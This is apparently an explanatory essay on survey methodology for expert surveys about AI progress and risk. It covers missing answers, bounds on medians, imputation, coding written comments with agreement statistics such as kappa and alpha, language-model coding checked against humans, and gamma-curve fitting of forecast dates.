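Answers are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on things the researchers have recorded. Despite the name, such gaps can follow a strong pattern. One possible example comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), where people who had taken part in an earlier survey received the questions they had seen before, while newcomers received a fresh random draw. Suppose that 100 of 700 participants are returning, and that 60% of them see a certain question, compared with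 20% of the newcomers. The returning participants then supply 60 of the 180 answers, or a third, although they make up only a seventh of the sample. If they expect later dates than newcomers do, a plain average comes out too late. The analyst can correct this by averaging the two groups separately and combining them in the ratio 1 to 6. The problem arises only if the earlier surveys allocated questions in different proportions from the 2022 draw.

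Answers are *missing not at random* if the chance of a gap depends on the missing answer itself, even after the analyst accounts for all the recorded data. For example, a participant who believes that machines will never replace AI researchers may leave a question blank because it asks for a number of years. The remaining answers then make the group look more confident of automation than it is. The collected data can't show whether this has happened, because checking would require the missing answers.

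### The 149 and 162 answers of 2022

Random assignment makes the results less precise without biasing them. The 149 answers to the general extinction wording in 2022 had a mean of 15.7% and a standard deviation of 22.1 points, so the standard error of the mean was 1.8 points (22.1 ÷ √149). If all 738 participants had answered, the standard error would have been 0.8 points.

The loss of precision matters when analysts compare wordings. Another 162 participants estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, and their mean was higher, at 20.5%. That looks illogical, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise between two random groups, or that people find a more detailed story more plausible. Noise was a fair explanation in 2022, when the gap of 4.8 points was only about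 1.7 times its standard error. In 2023 the gap was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the groups were much larger, so the gap was about 2.7 times its standard error and chance was a much less likely explanation.

Some readers took the small numbers of answers to mean that participants had refused to answer. The article *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* divides the 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited and reports a response rate of 4%. That calculation counts everyone who was not randomly assigned the question as having declined it. If nearly everyone who saw the question answered it, about 22% of participants were assigned it (162 ÷ 738). The same share of everyone invited is about 940 people, and 162 out of 940 is 17%, the response rate of the whole survey.

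The article criticizes the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. That claim is still too strong, because it generalizes from 162 respondents to the whole profession. Sampling error alone gives a share near 50% a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points.

### How many people skipped or left in 2023

Participants in the 2023 survey probably seldom avoided particular questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, according to Grace and colleagues. This average excludes demographic questions, written answers and questions that appeared only after a particular earlier answer. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

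The lowest answer rate was 90.3%, for the number of years until machines can do the work of an AI researcher. Only participants in the fixed-probabilities framing saw the question in this form. The team doesn't explain why people skipped it, but some may have thought the answer was "never", and others may have been tired after a series of similar questions.

Counts from two other questions show where people dropped out. The only question participants could not skip had them divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, and everyone who saw it answered. It has 2,704 answers from 2,778 participants, so 74 people must have left the survey before completing it. The extinction question came later, and its three wordings have 2,637 answers in total, so 141 people did not answer it. At least 74 of them had already left the survey, so at most 67 people, or 2.4% of the sample, could have seen an extinction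 question and skipped it.

AI Impacts uses the completion rate to answer the suspicion that researchers who find talk of extinction absurd quit the survey when they reach it, leaving mostly worried respondents. Since 95% of participants reached the end, this can't have happened on a large scale. The 95% excludes people who looked at the questions but closed the survey without answering any. These people, about 15% of those who looked, are counted as non-participants.

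### Forced answers and "don't know"

Making a question compulsory prevents people from skipping it but may lower the quality of the answers. A participant with no opinion about the long-run effects of AI had to divide 100% among the five outcomes or abandon the survey. Some may have entered arbitrary numbers that added up to 100%. An analyst could look for signs of this by counting how many people gave 20% to every outcome, though a few of them will have actually held that view.

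Participants could leave the other questions blank, but the answer options that AI Impacts prints for the 2022 survey include no "don't know". This could particularly affect the middle of a scale. When the survey asked how likely it is that an argument for explosive technological progress is broadly correct, 21% chose "about even chance (41-60%)", the middle of five options from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely". Some of them had presumably weighed the argument and arrived at 50%, but others may have picked the middle because they had no idea, and their answers look the same in the data. Adding "don't know" would separate the two groups, but it would also let people avoid a hard question they could have answered with a little thought. Offering it to a random half of the participants would show how much difference it makes.

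### The worst case for a median

Even without knowing what the missing people think, an analyst can work out how far they could move a median. Suppose that 1,000 people see a question, 950 answer it, and all 50 who don't would have given answers below the true median. The true median has 500 people below it. Since 50 of them are missing, it has 450 of the 950 collected answers below it, which puts it at the 47th percentile of those answers. In general, if a share *m* is missing and all of it lies below the median, the true median sits at this percentile of the observed answers:

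(0.5 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

For *m* = 5% this gives 47.4%, and for *m* = 10% it gives 44.4%. If all the missing answers lie above the median instead, the formula becomes 0.5 ÷ (1 − *m*), which gives 52.6% and 55.6%. The median stays within these limits regardless of why people left or what they believe.

AI Impacts applied this reasoning to the two questions about extinction-like outcomes in its 2023 survey. It supposed that the least worried 5% of participants left early and that the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second question. The true medians would then lie at about the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the collected answers, and the answers at both percentiles were still 5%. This calculation assumes more missing answers to the second question than there were. Only 5.1% of participants lack an answer to it for any reason, so the 47th percentile is low enough.

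However, the test combines the three wordings of the extinction question. Each wording can be checked separately with a simpler version of the same rule. The median is certain to be at least *x* if the share of answers at or above *x*, multiplied by 1 − *m*, is at least one half. For the question about five outcomes, 57.8% of answers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more. Multiplying by 0.973 to allow for the 74 missing people leaves 56.2%, so the median would be at least 5% whatever they had answered. For the median to fall below 5%, more than 13% of participants would have to be missing, all with answers below 5%.

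The published median for the wording about human inability to control AI is 10%, but the margin is much thinner here. Of those who answered, 51.4% gave 10% or more. If 5.1% of answers to this wording are missing, the same share as for the three wordings together, then those who gave 10% or more make up 48.8% of everyone asked, just short of half. The true median could therefore be below 10%, but only if nearly all the people with missing answers would have answered below 10%. AI Impacts summarises the results as a median of at least 5%, which is safer than quoting 10%.

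None of this can be assumed for 2022, when 559 of the 738 participants answered the question about five outcomes. If everyone was meant to see it, as in 2023, 24% of the answers are missing, and in the worst case the true median is the 34th percentile of the recorded answers. A quarter of the respondents answered 0% and the recorded median was 5%, so the true median could be anywhere from just above 0% to 5%. The published 2022 question list doesn't include the survey flow, and AI Impacts says only that some of the responses were partial, so readers can't tell whether the other 179 participants left early or never saw the question.

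Means can be bounded in the same way if the possible answers have a minimum and a maximum. Answers to the general extinction wording had a mean of 16.2% in 2023. If 5.1% of answers are missing, the true mean lies between 15.4% (if all the missing answers were 0%) and 20.5% (if all were 100%). The mean number of years until a milestone has no such upper bound, because a missing answer could be any number of years.

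### The 214 people without forecasts in 2019

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had far more missing forecasts. Of its 524 respondents, 214 gave none. Cleaning removed another 14, and 289 of the remaining 296 contributed to the forecast for human-level machine intelligence. If the 14 removed in cleaning also count as missing, the share is 228 of 524, or 43.5%.

With so many answers missing, the worst-case bounds are too wide to be of much use. The true median could lie anywhere between the 11th and the 89th percentile of the 296 remaining respondents. The actual error is probably much smaller. Suppose that 60% of the missing people would have given dates later than the observed median, instead of the 50% expected if they were like the others. The observed median would then be at about the 46th percentile of the full group, a modest error. But the survey doesn't show whether 60% is a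 reasonable guess.

The reasons for the 214 gaps are also unclear. Zhang and colleagues report that a technical error left some questions out of the surveys sent to part of the sample. They sent a corrected version, which people completed in March 2020, about five months after the main survey closed. They don't say which questions were missing or how many people were affected. If the error affected an arbitrary part of the sample and removed the forecasting questions, some of the 214 never had the chance to answer, and those gaps would not bias the results. But anyone who ignored the corrected version chose not to take part, and that choice could depend on their interest in forecasting.

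The question about the long-run impact of machine intelligence received 373 answers, of which 68 to 84 came from a separate group of people who had also taken the 2016 survey. That leaves 289 to 305 answers from the main sample, close to the 310 people who gave any forecast. The similar counts suggest that many of the 214 people without a forecast were missing the whole section on AI progress, rather than just skipping the questions that required dates. The data could confirm this if the same people lack both answers. Leaving the survey early would produce this pattern, and so would the technical error.

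Leaving out the 214 assumes that they would have given much the same range of forecasts as the 310 who remained. The published evidence doesn't show whether this is true. Zhang and colleagues compared the characteristics of respondents and non-respondents and found no worrying bias, but they counted all 524 as respondents, including the 214 who are absent from every forecast. The team had collected public information on all 524, including citations and place of work, so it could have compared the 214 with the 310. It could also have compared their answers to the survey's questions on ethics, governance and immigration.

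Missing answers may be related to respondents' opinions, but the evidence is weak. In one regression, people who gave forecasts but had no recorded answer on how familiar they were with AI safety expected human-level machine intelligence about 41% sooner than otherwise similar respondents (a coefficient of −0.532, with the logarithm of the number of years as the outcome). The result is no longer statistically significant when the model includes more variables, and the team warns that none of its significant predictors would survive a correction for the number of tests.

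### Leaving gaps or filling them

Analysts have three common ways to proceed once they know what the gaps are.

*Complete-case analysis* keeps only the people who answered every question that an analysis uses. It is simple, and every figure describes the same people, but it is generally safe only if the gaps are completely random or very few. It would leave nobody if applied to the entire ESPAI questionnaire, because no participant sees all the questions.

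*Available-case analysis* uses everyone who answered the question at hand. Grace and colleagues use this method, so their sample size is 774 for one result and 2,704 for another. This is sensible for ESPAI 2023, where random assignment explains most of the gaps and few people skipped anything. The 2019 forecasts also come from available cases, but the method needs more justification there because 43.5% of respondents are missing, for partly unknown reasons.

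Within a single date question, the ESPAI team is stricter and deletes a forecast if any of the three numbers is missing. This may be the least defensible gap in the data. A participant who enters 20 years for a 10% chance and 80 for a 50% chance, but leaves the 90% field empty, may mean "never", and deleting the forecast then causes the same bias as deleting a typed "never". The calculation doesn't require the deletion, because the team fits a curve with two adjustable parameters, which two points are enough to determine. Running the analysis with and without these partial forecasts would show whether deleting them changes the results.

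*Multiple imputation* fills each gap with several plausible values. The analyst first builds a model that predicts the missing answer from the participant's other answers. From this model the analyst draws a random value for every gap, which produces one completed data set, and then repeats the draw to make, say, five. The final estimate is the average of the five results. Its variance has two parts:

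total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*M*) × *B*

Here *W* is the average sampling variance within the completed data sets, *B* is the variance between their results, and *M* is the number of data sets. Suppose the five means are 15.8, 16.0, 16.2, 16.4 and 16.6, and *W* is 0.40. Then *B* is 0.10, the total variance is 0.40 + 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.52, and the standard error is 0.72 instead of 0.63. The standard error is larger because the analyst doesn't know the missing answers. Filling each gap only once, with the average for instance, would make the result look more precise than it is.

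Multiple imputation works well when answers are missing at random and the other questions predict them. Neither survey team describes using it for forecasts, and it would probably have made little difference in the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's forecasts for narrow milestones and their forecast for human-level machine intelligence, and background characteristics predicted the forecasts poorly. A model based on such weak relationships would give the 214 people with missing forecasts much the same range of dates as the other 296, and an analyst who leaves those people out already assumes this. To see how much it would matter if their forecasts differed, an analyst could make the filled-in dates, for example, 25% or 50% later and report how much the result changes.

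Zhang and colleagues handled gaps in the explanatory variables of their regressions more simply. Where more than 10% of a variable's values were missing, they added another variable marking who had a gap. This kept all 289 people in the analysis and revealed the result about familiarity with AI safety. However, it can distort the estimated effects of the other variables, because the model can't adjust for the real values that are missing.

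Imputation also can't recover a relationship that nobody has observed. Different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, so if an analyst filled in FAOL dates for the people who forecast HLMI, the gap between each person's two dates would depend on the relationship the analyst had assumed.

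## Coding written answers

Surveys of AI researchers also collect comments in the participants' own words. Before an analyst can report how many people mentioned unemployment, someone has to decide which comments count as mentioning it. Survey researchers call this sorting *coding*, and the list of categories and their definitions a *codebook*.

Coders have more freedom than analysts who clean numerical answers, because a comment often has more than one sensible reading. "Machines will make all the decisions" could be about unemployment, democracy or loss of control over AI, and the published count depends on which reading the coder picks.

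### Six comments about AI risk

Take six invented replies to the question "What very bad outcome from AI worries you most?":

1. "Nobody will be able to tell what is true any more."
2. "A government that watches everyone and can never be voted out."
3. "Systems with goals of their own that we can't switch off."
4. "Mass unemployment while a handful of companies own everything."
5. "The bubble bursts and funding for the whole field disappears."
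6. "Same as nuclear weapons."

To draft a codebook, the analyst reads a sample of the comments, perhaps 50 out of several hundred, and notes which ideas recur. For these six, a first draft might look like this:

| Category | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| False information | AI deceives people or makes it hard to know what is true | honest mistakes by a chatbot |
| Lost work | people lose jobs or pay to machines | researchers lose funding |
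| Concentrated power | a state, company or small group uses AI to dominate others | an AI system itself takes over |
| Loss of control | AI systems act against human wishes and people can't stop them | people use AI to cause harm on purpose |
| Other | a clear answer that fits no category above | vague answers |
| Unclear | the coder can't tell what the writer meant | clear answers on unlisted topics |

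The exclusions in the right-hand column are for borderline cases. Comments 2 and 3 both describe something that people can't remove from power, and they get different codes only because of the exclusions.

Comment 4 fits both "lost work" and "concentrated power". Two of the six participants count as mentioning concentrated power if coders may give a comment several codes, but only one does if coders must pick a single code and choose the harm that comes first. Allowing several codes loses less information, but the percentages can then add up to more than 100, which the analyst should tell readers.

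Comment 5 is clear but fits none of the named categories, so it goes under "other". Comment 6 goes under "unclear" because the writer could be thinking of mass death, an arms race or an accident. Keeping these categories separate helps because many "other" answers suggest that the codebook lacks a category, while many "unclear" answers suggest that the question needs rewording.

Two people then code the same comments without seeing each other's decisions. These should be comments that were not used to draft the codebook, since the definitions will fit the drafting sample unusually well. The coders then compare their codes and discuss the differences. For example, if one coder put comment 6 under "unclear" and the other put it under "loss of control", they might settle on "unclear", add a rule that a comparison with another technology needs a stated harm, and recheck the earlier comments against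 the new rule. Researchers should publish the agreement figure from before this discussion, because by the end the coders agree on everything.

The last step is to count people rather than mentions. Otherwise, someone who brings up unemployment three times counts as three people.

The categories in this example came from the comments. An analyst could also fix them in advance, for instance by using the eleven scenarios that ESPAI asks participants to rate for concern. Fixed categories make surveys and years comparable, and they stop the analyst from inventing categories that suit a favoured conclusion. But they hide themes the analyst didn't expect. If 40 people had written something like comment 5, the analyst would still have to code them all as "other". Categories drawn from the answers would show that pattern, though another team reading the same comments might choose different ones.

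### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders agree on some comments by luck. If each marks a random 10% of comments as being about loss of control without reading any of them, they will still agree on about 82% of the comments (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose coders A and B decide whether each of 200 comments mentions loss of control:

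| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: no | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

They agree on 170 comments, so the observed agreement is 0.85. A said yes to 25% of the comments and B to 30%. By chance, both would say yes to 7.5% (0.25 × 0.30) and both would say no to 52.5% (0.75 × 0.70), which gives an expected agreement of 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.625.

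In the table, B alone said yes 20 times and A alone only 10 times, so B probably reads the category more broadly. Kappa does not show this difference. The published share would be 25% with A's codes and 30% with B's. A clearer definition might fix this, whereas scattered disagreements in both directions would point to carelessness or vague comments.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

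alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the table above, alpha is 0.62, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is the better choice when there are more than two coders or when some coders skipped some comments, because basic kappa needs two people who both coded everything. Alpha can also account for how far apart two codes are. For example, coders might sort interviewees into those who expect a company to keep a model internal, those who say it depends and those who expect a public release. Confusing "internal" with "public" is then a worse mistake than confusing "internal" with "it depends". Weighted kappa also accounts for this, but only for two coders.

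Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds are conventions. Codes with an alpha of 0.62 may be good enough to show that a theme exists, but not that it became 5 percentage points more common between two surveys.

Both measures are unreliable when there are few comments. With 200 comments, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.625 runs from about 0.50 to 0.75. With 25 comments and the same proportions, it runs from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so it is hard to tell poor coding from excellent coding.

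Rare categories cause a similar problem even in a large set. Suppose that both coders find a theme in 2 of 200 comments, A alone finds it in another 3, and B alone in another 3. They agree on 97% of the comments, but kappa is only 0.38. If B had also found the theme in one of A's 3 comments, kappa would be 0.53. When one decision changes kappa this much, the four counts in the table are more informative than kappa or alpha.

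### Job families for the last occupation

Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that ESPAI 2023 participants expected to be among the last automated into the job families of O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. These were the five most common:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
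| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

The O*NET scheme existed before the survey, so nobody could shape it to fit the answers, and anyone can look up where an occupation belongs. But it groups jobs by field of work, while the interesting question is why people think machines will struggle with a job. Novelists and professional athletes share a family, although a participant would name them for different reasons. Psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and mental health counselors are in three different families, so if 30 participants had named these jobs because patients want to talk to a human being, the published counts would not show this shared reason.

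Coders could add a second code for the reason a participant chose a job, such as physical skill, human contact or original research. But they would have to guess the reason from a job title alone. Someone who writes "surgeon" may be thinking of physical skill or of who takes responsibility when a patient dies. The survey would need to ask participants why they chose the job.

Computer and mathematical jobs may also have ranked first for several reasons. This job family includes the respondents' own profession. They may know better than others how hard their work is to automate, or they may want to believe it is hard. The questionnaire had also just asked them about AI researchers and surgeons, whose families ranked first and third, and these examples may have influenced their answers. But it had also asked about truck drivers and retail salespeople, whose families didn't reach the top five,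 so the examples alone can't explain the ranking.

Grace and colleagues name the scheme and give the counts, but they don't say who sorted the answers or whether a second person checked them. This hardly matters for most job titles, such as "electrician", because they are easy to classify. It matters for answers like "researcher" or "scientist", which could belong to either of the two largest families. If a second coder moved eight answers from the largest family to the second largest, their order would reverse, to 83 answers and 85. The finding that technical and scientific jobs were popular answers is therefore more reliable than the finding that computer and mathematical jobs came first.

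Readers also need to know how many people gave a written answer, but the published counts don't include that total. The five families contain 312 answers, and 774 people contributed to the FAOL forecast in the same block of questions. The 91 answers could therefore be between about 12% (91 ÷ 774) and 29% (91 ÷ 312) of all written answers.

### Themes from 25 interviews

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) drew their categories from the answers. They interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI systems that could take over AI research. Field read the transcripts, tagged ideas that came up in more than one interview and grouped the tags into broader themes.

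For example, twelve transcripts mention protecting a competitive advantage as a reason why a company might keep such a system to itself, ten mention limited computing power and six mention security. Computing power also appears under another theme, because 11 interviewees described it as a possible limit on progress. A reader has to follow the argument to separate the idea that companies will save their computers for their own research from the idea that there won't be enough computers for an explosive acceleration. A search for the word "compute" would have merged the two.

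Field alone developed the codes, so the study has no figure for agreement between coders, which the authors list as a limitation. Without one, nobody can tell whether another reader would have found the competitive argument in 12 transcripts or in 8. Field had also conducted the interviews. An interviewer remembers tone and context that a transcript loses, but also starts coding with a view of what people meant.

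Some of the paper's summary statements don't match its counts. The abstract lists power concentration as one of the two concerns participants raised most often, but the results section reports it in only 6 transcripts. The worry that automated research would amplify every other AI risk appears in 18 transcripts, and the worry that society would adapt too slowly appears in 17. The abstract also states that almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures, while the results section mentions five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. Both statements could be true, since a person can favour transparency without preferring it to fixed limits, but readers can't confirm "almost all" from the published codes.

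Field and colleagues write that they wanted to find out why researchers hold their views, and that they make no definitive claims about consensus. A single careful coder may be enough for that purpose, because the quotations show which arguments exist, and it doesn't much matter whether six people or nine made one of them. The exact count matters more in the paper's four figures, which sort participants by their overall position.

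### How Claude assigned positions

For the figures, Field and colleagues used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. They gave it one anonymized transcript at a time, each in a separate session, so that one interview couldn't affect how it coded the next. The example prompt that they publish concerns whether AI companies will release models that can do AI research. It instructs Claude to find all the relevant passages, copy out quotations and assign one of four codes:

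- 0: no clear position;
- 1: expects companies to keep the models internal;
- 2: uncertain, or says that it depends;
- 3: expects public release.

Claude also had to state whether the position was explicit, implied by the context or not addressed. Much of this is good practice, because with code 0 the model doesn't have to put every interviewee in a camp, and the quotations let a human check each decision. One could also redraw the figure using only the explicit positions.

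A serious flaw in the prompt is that it includes each interviewee's type of organisation, such as "Frontier Lab" or "Academia". One of the paper's main findings is that researchers at leading AI companies and academics think differently, and its figures group participants by affiliation. If Claude associates company researchers with confidence about AI, it could code ambiguous transcripts to fit that expectation and exaggerate the divide. The interviews contain other evidence for a divide, including several participants who describe one themselves, so the finding doesn't depend entirely on Claude's coding. Running the prompt again without the type of organisation would show how much of the pattern in the figures remains.

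The codes also need clearer boundaries. Code 2 covers both people who don't know what companies will do and people who are sure that it will vary by company. Participant 18 is hard to code even with a good definition, because this person expected companies to keep their strongest model for internal use and sell the public cheaper ones trained to imitate it. Field and colleagues quote the remark twice, once to show that a choice between internal and public is too simple and once as an argument for internal deployment. The wording differs slightly ("not economical" and "uneconomical"), which may be innocent editing, but it shows why an analyst should search the transcripts for every quotation that a model supplies.

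The paper doesn't report comparing Claude's codes with a human's or specify which version of Claude was used. A comparison would probably have been worthwhile, because the published numbers don't fully match. Of the 20 participants with a clear enough answer, half (10) expected companies to keep the models internal, 20% (4) expected public release, and the remaining 6 gave nuanced answers. Yet according to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. Even if all 6 nuanced answers count as internal, the total is only 16, so at least one of the 17 must be someone whom the figure shows as expecting public release or leaves out as unclear.

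Perhaps the 17 comes from Field's own reading, or from a looser definition that includes use by governments. The share who expect internal use is 68% by that count. By the other count it is 50%, or 40% if the five people without a clear position are included. With 25 transcripts and four figures, there were only about 100 positions to assign. Two people could have assigned them without a model, and their disagreements would have shown which positions were hard to judge.

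### Rationales by the million words

Machine coding is much easier to justify when there is too much text for people to read. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel write a rationale for each forecasting question, and according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first three survey waves produced 1.7 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 113 hours just to read them once.

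The institute has human and language-model judges score the rationales, and the best ones in each wave win prizes. Unlike coding, this scoring measures how good a rationale is rather than what it is about. The institute keeps the criteria secret so that participants can't write to please the judges, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what a high score means.

The report describes what panelists think mostly by quoting individual rationales alongside the numerical forecasts. For example, it quotes one expert who gives wide ranges because breakthroughs are hard to predict, and calls this a common sentiment. A reader would need a count to judge whether it is common. For the fourth wave, in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points readers to a separate analysis of the rationales in the full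 results.

Anyone who counts themes in these texts also has to allow for their length. 25% of the experts' rationales are longer than 100 words, compared with 47% of those by superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts). Because longer texts have room for more arguments, superforecasters could mention historical trends, regulation and energy costs more often than experts without giving any of them more weight. Comparing rationales of similar length would remove much of this effect.

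### Can a language model replace a coder?

Recent studies of related tasks are encouraging, although none of the three below tested short survey comments. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), from the American Journal of Political Science (AJPS), used language models to place political texts on numerical scales. Repeating the analysis with the same models three months later gave results that correlated above 0.95 with the originals. Other models, which anyone can download and keep, also gave consistent results. For agreements between coalition parties, the models' estimates fitted theoretical predictions better than traditional hand-coding did.

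These results show that the method is repeatable, but it can still be consistently wrong. For example, a model might code "same as nuclear weapons" as a prediction of extinction both now and three months later. Agreement between different models is better evidence of accuracy, although the models were trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. The fit with theory is harder to interpret because the models' training data may have included the theory.

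A correlation is also a weaker standard than kappa or alpha. If one coder rates four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their ratings correlate perfectly but never match. That may be fine for ranking political parties, but not when the published result is the number of comments in a category. Misreading a sentence also does less harm in a long political document than in a survey comment, which may contain only four words.

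In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) used an LLM to help with a more specialised task, scoring cognitive science articles for realism, which roughly means treating a mathematical model as a description of what the brain really does. Articles on perception and movement scored 8.8 points higher than articles on higher-level thinking, as specialists had long suspected. Subject experts led the work, and the team published its reference annotations so that others can check the scores. The team expects the approach to carry over to similarly demanding theoretical tasks but not to all qualitative analysis, and the same caution applies to coding comments about AI risk.

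Karvetski and six co-authors (2026) had language models score forecasters' rationales for 60 patterns of reasoning, then checked whether the scores predicted the accuracy of the forecasts. In a preregistered analysis of more than 55,000 forecasts with rationales, the scores predicted accuracy better than older methods of text analysis did. The models had no control over the outcomes, so this is good evidence that the scores capture something useful. Showing that each score measures the pattern it is named after would still require a comparison with human readers. Most ESPAI questions, such as those about the long-run impact of AI, can't be used for this kind of test yet because the outcomes aren't known.

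The main danger for survey research is that a small error rate can greatly inflate the count of a rare theme. Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments mention human extinction. A model finds 45 of them but also wrongly flags 38 (4%) of the other 950. It codes 957 of the 1,000 comments correctly, yet it counts 83 mentions instead of 50, an excess of two thirds. Kappa between the model's codes and the correct ones is only 0.66, which is a better warning of the problem than the 96% agreement.

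If people code a random sample by hand, the analyst can estimate both error rates and correct the total:

corrected share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the correction gives (8.3% − 4%) ÷ (90% − 4%), or 5%, which is correct. But the result is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If a modest hand-coded sample put that rate at 2% instead of 4%, the corrected share would be 7.2%. For a rare theme, it is better to have a person read all 83 flagged comments to remove the false alarms, then read a sample of the rest to estimate how many mentions the model missed.

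A language model is a reasonable choice for coding thousands of comments if its output is checked in this way. It applies one set of instructions throughout, and the analyst can rerun it within hours when the codebook changes, whereas human coders would have to start again. The check is needed because the error rates are otherwise unknown, and collecting more comments doesn't help, since the model repeats the same mistakes in all of them.

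### What people don't mention

Even perfect coding only shows what people wrote. A respondent who mentions unemployment but not extinction may think extinction is impossible, or may have had only a minute and written the first thing that came to mind.

The extinction questions in ESPAI also cover severe disempowerment, so a participant who answers 5% may be thinking of something other than everyone dying. AI Impacts reports that some respondents named risks other than extinction in their comments, and treats this as some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. But the team noticed these remarks while reading some of the comments and did not count them, so we can't tell from them how many participants had other outcomes in mind.

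Even a full count of the comments wouldn't show how many participants had outcomes other than extinction in mind, because only a random subset saw the additional open questions, and not everyone who sees a comment box writes in it. Suppose that 400 people see the box, 150 write something and 30 of them name another outcome. That is 20% of those who wrote and 7.5% of those who saw the box. The 30 are a minimum, since the other 370 people may have had such an outcome in mind without mentioning it, so the true share could be far higher than either figure.

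The same reasoning applies to smaller counts. AI Impacts reports that four people named the survey's lead author, Katja Grace, in their written answers in 2024. More participants may have recognised her name, because nobody had asked them about it. Similarly, the five interviewees who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits often brought it up without Field asking directly. The other 20 may have agreed, disagreed or never thought about it.

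This also helps to explain why surveys can seem to contradict each other. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in the open question mentioned earlier, which measures only what comes to mind first. When ESPAI 2023 asked directly about extremely bad outcomes, 38% gave them at least a 10% chance. A researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe in the long run and still worry more about false information this year.

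Volunteered themes are still useful for comparisons if everyone gets the same question in the same format. If mentions of unemployment then doubled from one year to the next, the topic probably became more prominent in people's minds, even though neither year's count measures the share of participants who hold a particular opinion about it. To measure that share, the survey has to ask everyone about the topic directly. For example, ESPAI could follow its extinction question by asking participants to divide their stated probability between the death of all humans and other outcomes. A participant who entered 0% for the death of all humans would then have expressed a view on it.

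## Turning typed numbers into a forecast date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 forecast for HLMI by fitting a smooth curve to each participant's three pairs of year and probability, averaging the 1,714 curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. Among participants who typed a number of years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043. Among those who typed probabilities, the median answer for 40 years ahead, or 2063, was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes 2047 as a median estimate, which many readers will wrongly take to mean the middle answer.

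### Why fit a curve

An analyst interested in only one question in one format can stop at medians like these. Adamczewski thinks that may be the better choice, because it adds nothing to what people typed. Comparing answers across formats, survey rounds or questions is harder. Half of the participants gave years and the other half gave probabilities, so their answers can't be averaged together directly. "20 years from now" meant 2036 in the first survey and 2043 in the third. Even within the fixed-years format, the last date is 40 years away for HLMI and 50 for FAOL.

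A curve solves these problems by giving every participant a probability for every year, but participants entered only three numbers and never saw the curve. Someone who enters 10%, 30% and 60% for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead may think that the milestone is nearly certain by year 80, or that progress will stall after year 50. The analyst's choice of curve determines which probabilities that person is assigned after year 50. Survey software could instead draw the curve and let participants adjust it, but this would make the questionnaire longer.

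### The gamma curve

ESPAI uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often apply to waiting times. Two numbers define each curve, the shape *k* and the scale *θ*. The probability density at *t* years from now is

f(t) = t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ) ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k)

where Γ(k) is the gamma function, which makes the total area under the density equal 1. The cumulative curve F(t) is the area between 0 and *t*.

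The scale *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the number of years to each forecast date. The shape *k* sets how the yearly chance of reaching the milestone changes over time. When *k* is 1, a milestone that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving in every year, and the cumulative curve is F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ). When *k* is larger, that chance starts near zero and rises, which fits someone who thinks success is unlikely in the next few years.

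Two numbers can't generally match three points. Because the scale stretches all dates equally, the ratios between a curve's dates depend on the shape alone. The invented participant at the start expected to wait 15, 60 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines can do every occupation. Her 50% date is 4 times her 10% date, and her 90% date is 3.3 times her 50% date. A gamma curve with a shape of 1 has the right ratio between the two later dates but the wrong one between the two earlier dates. With a shape of about 1.5, it is the other way round:

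| | Within 15 years | Within 60 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma curve, shape 1 | 16% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma curve, shape about 1.5 | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Gamma curve with the smallest squared error | 12% | 48% | 92% |

ESPAI's method picks the curve in the last row, which slightly misses all three points. The curve reaches 50% after about 63 years, although the participant typed 60.

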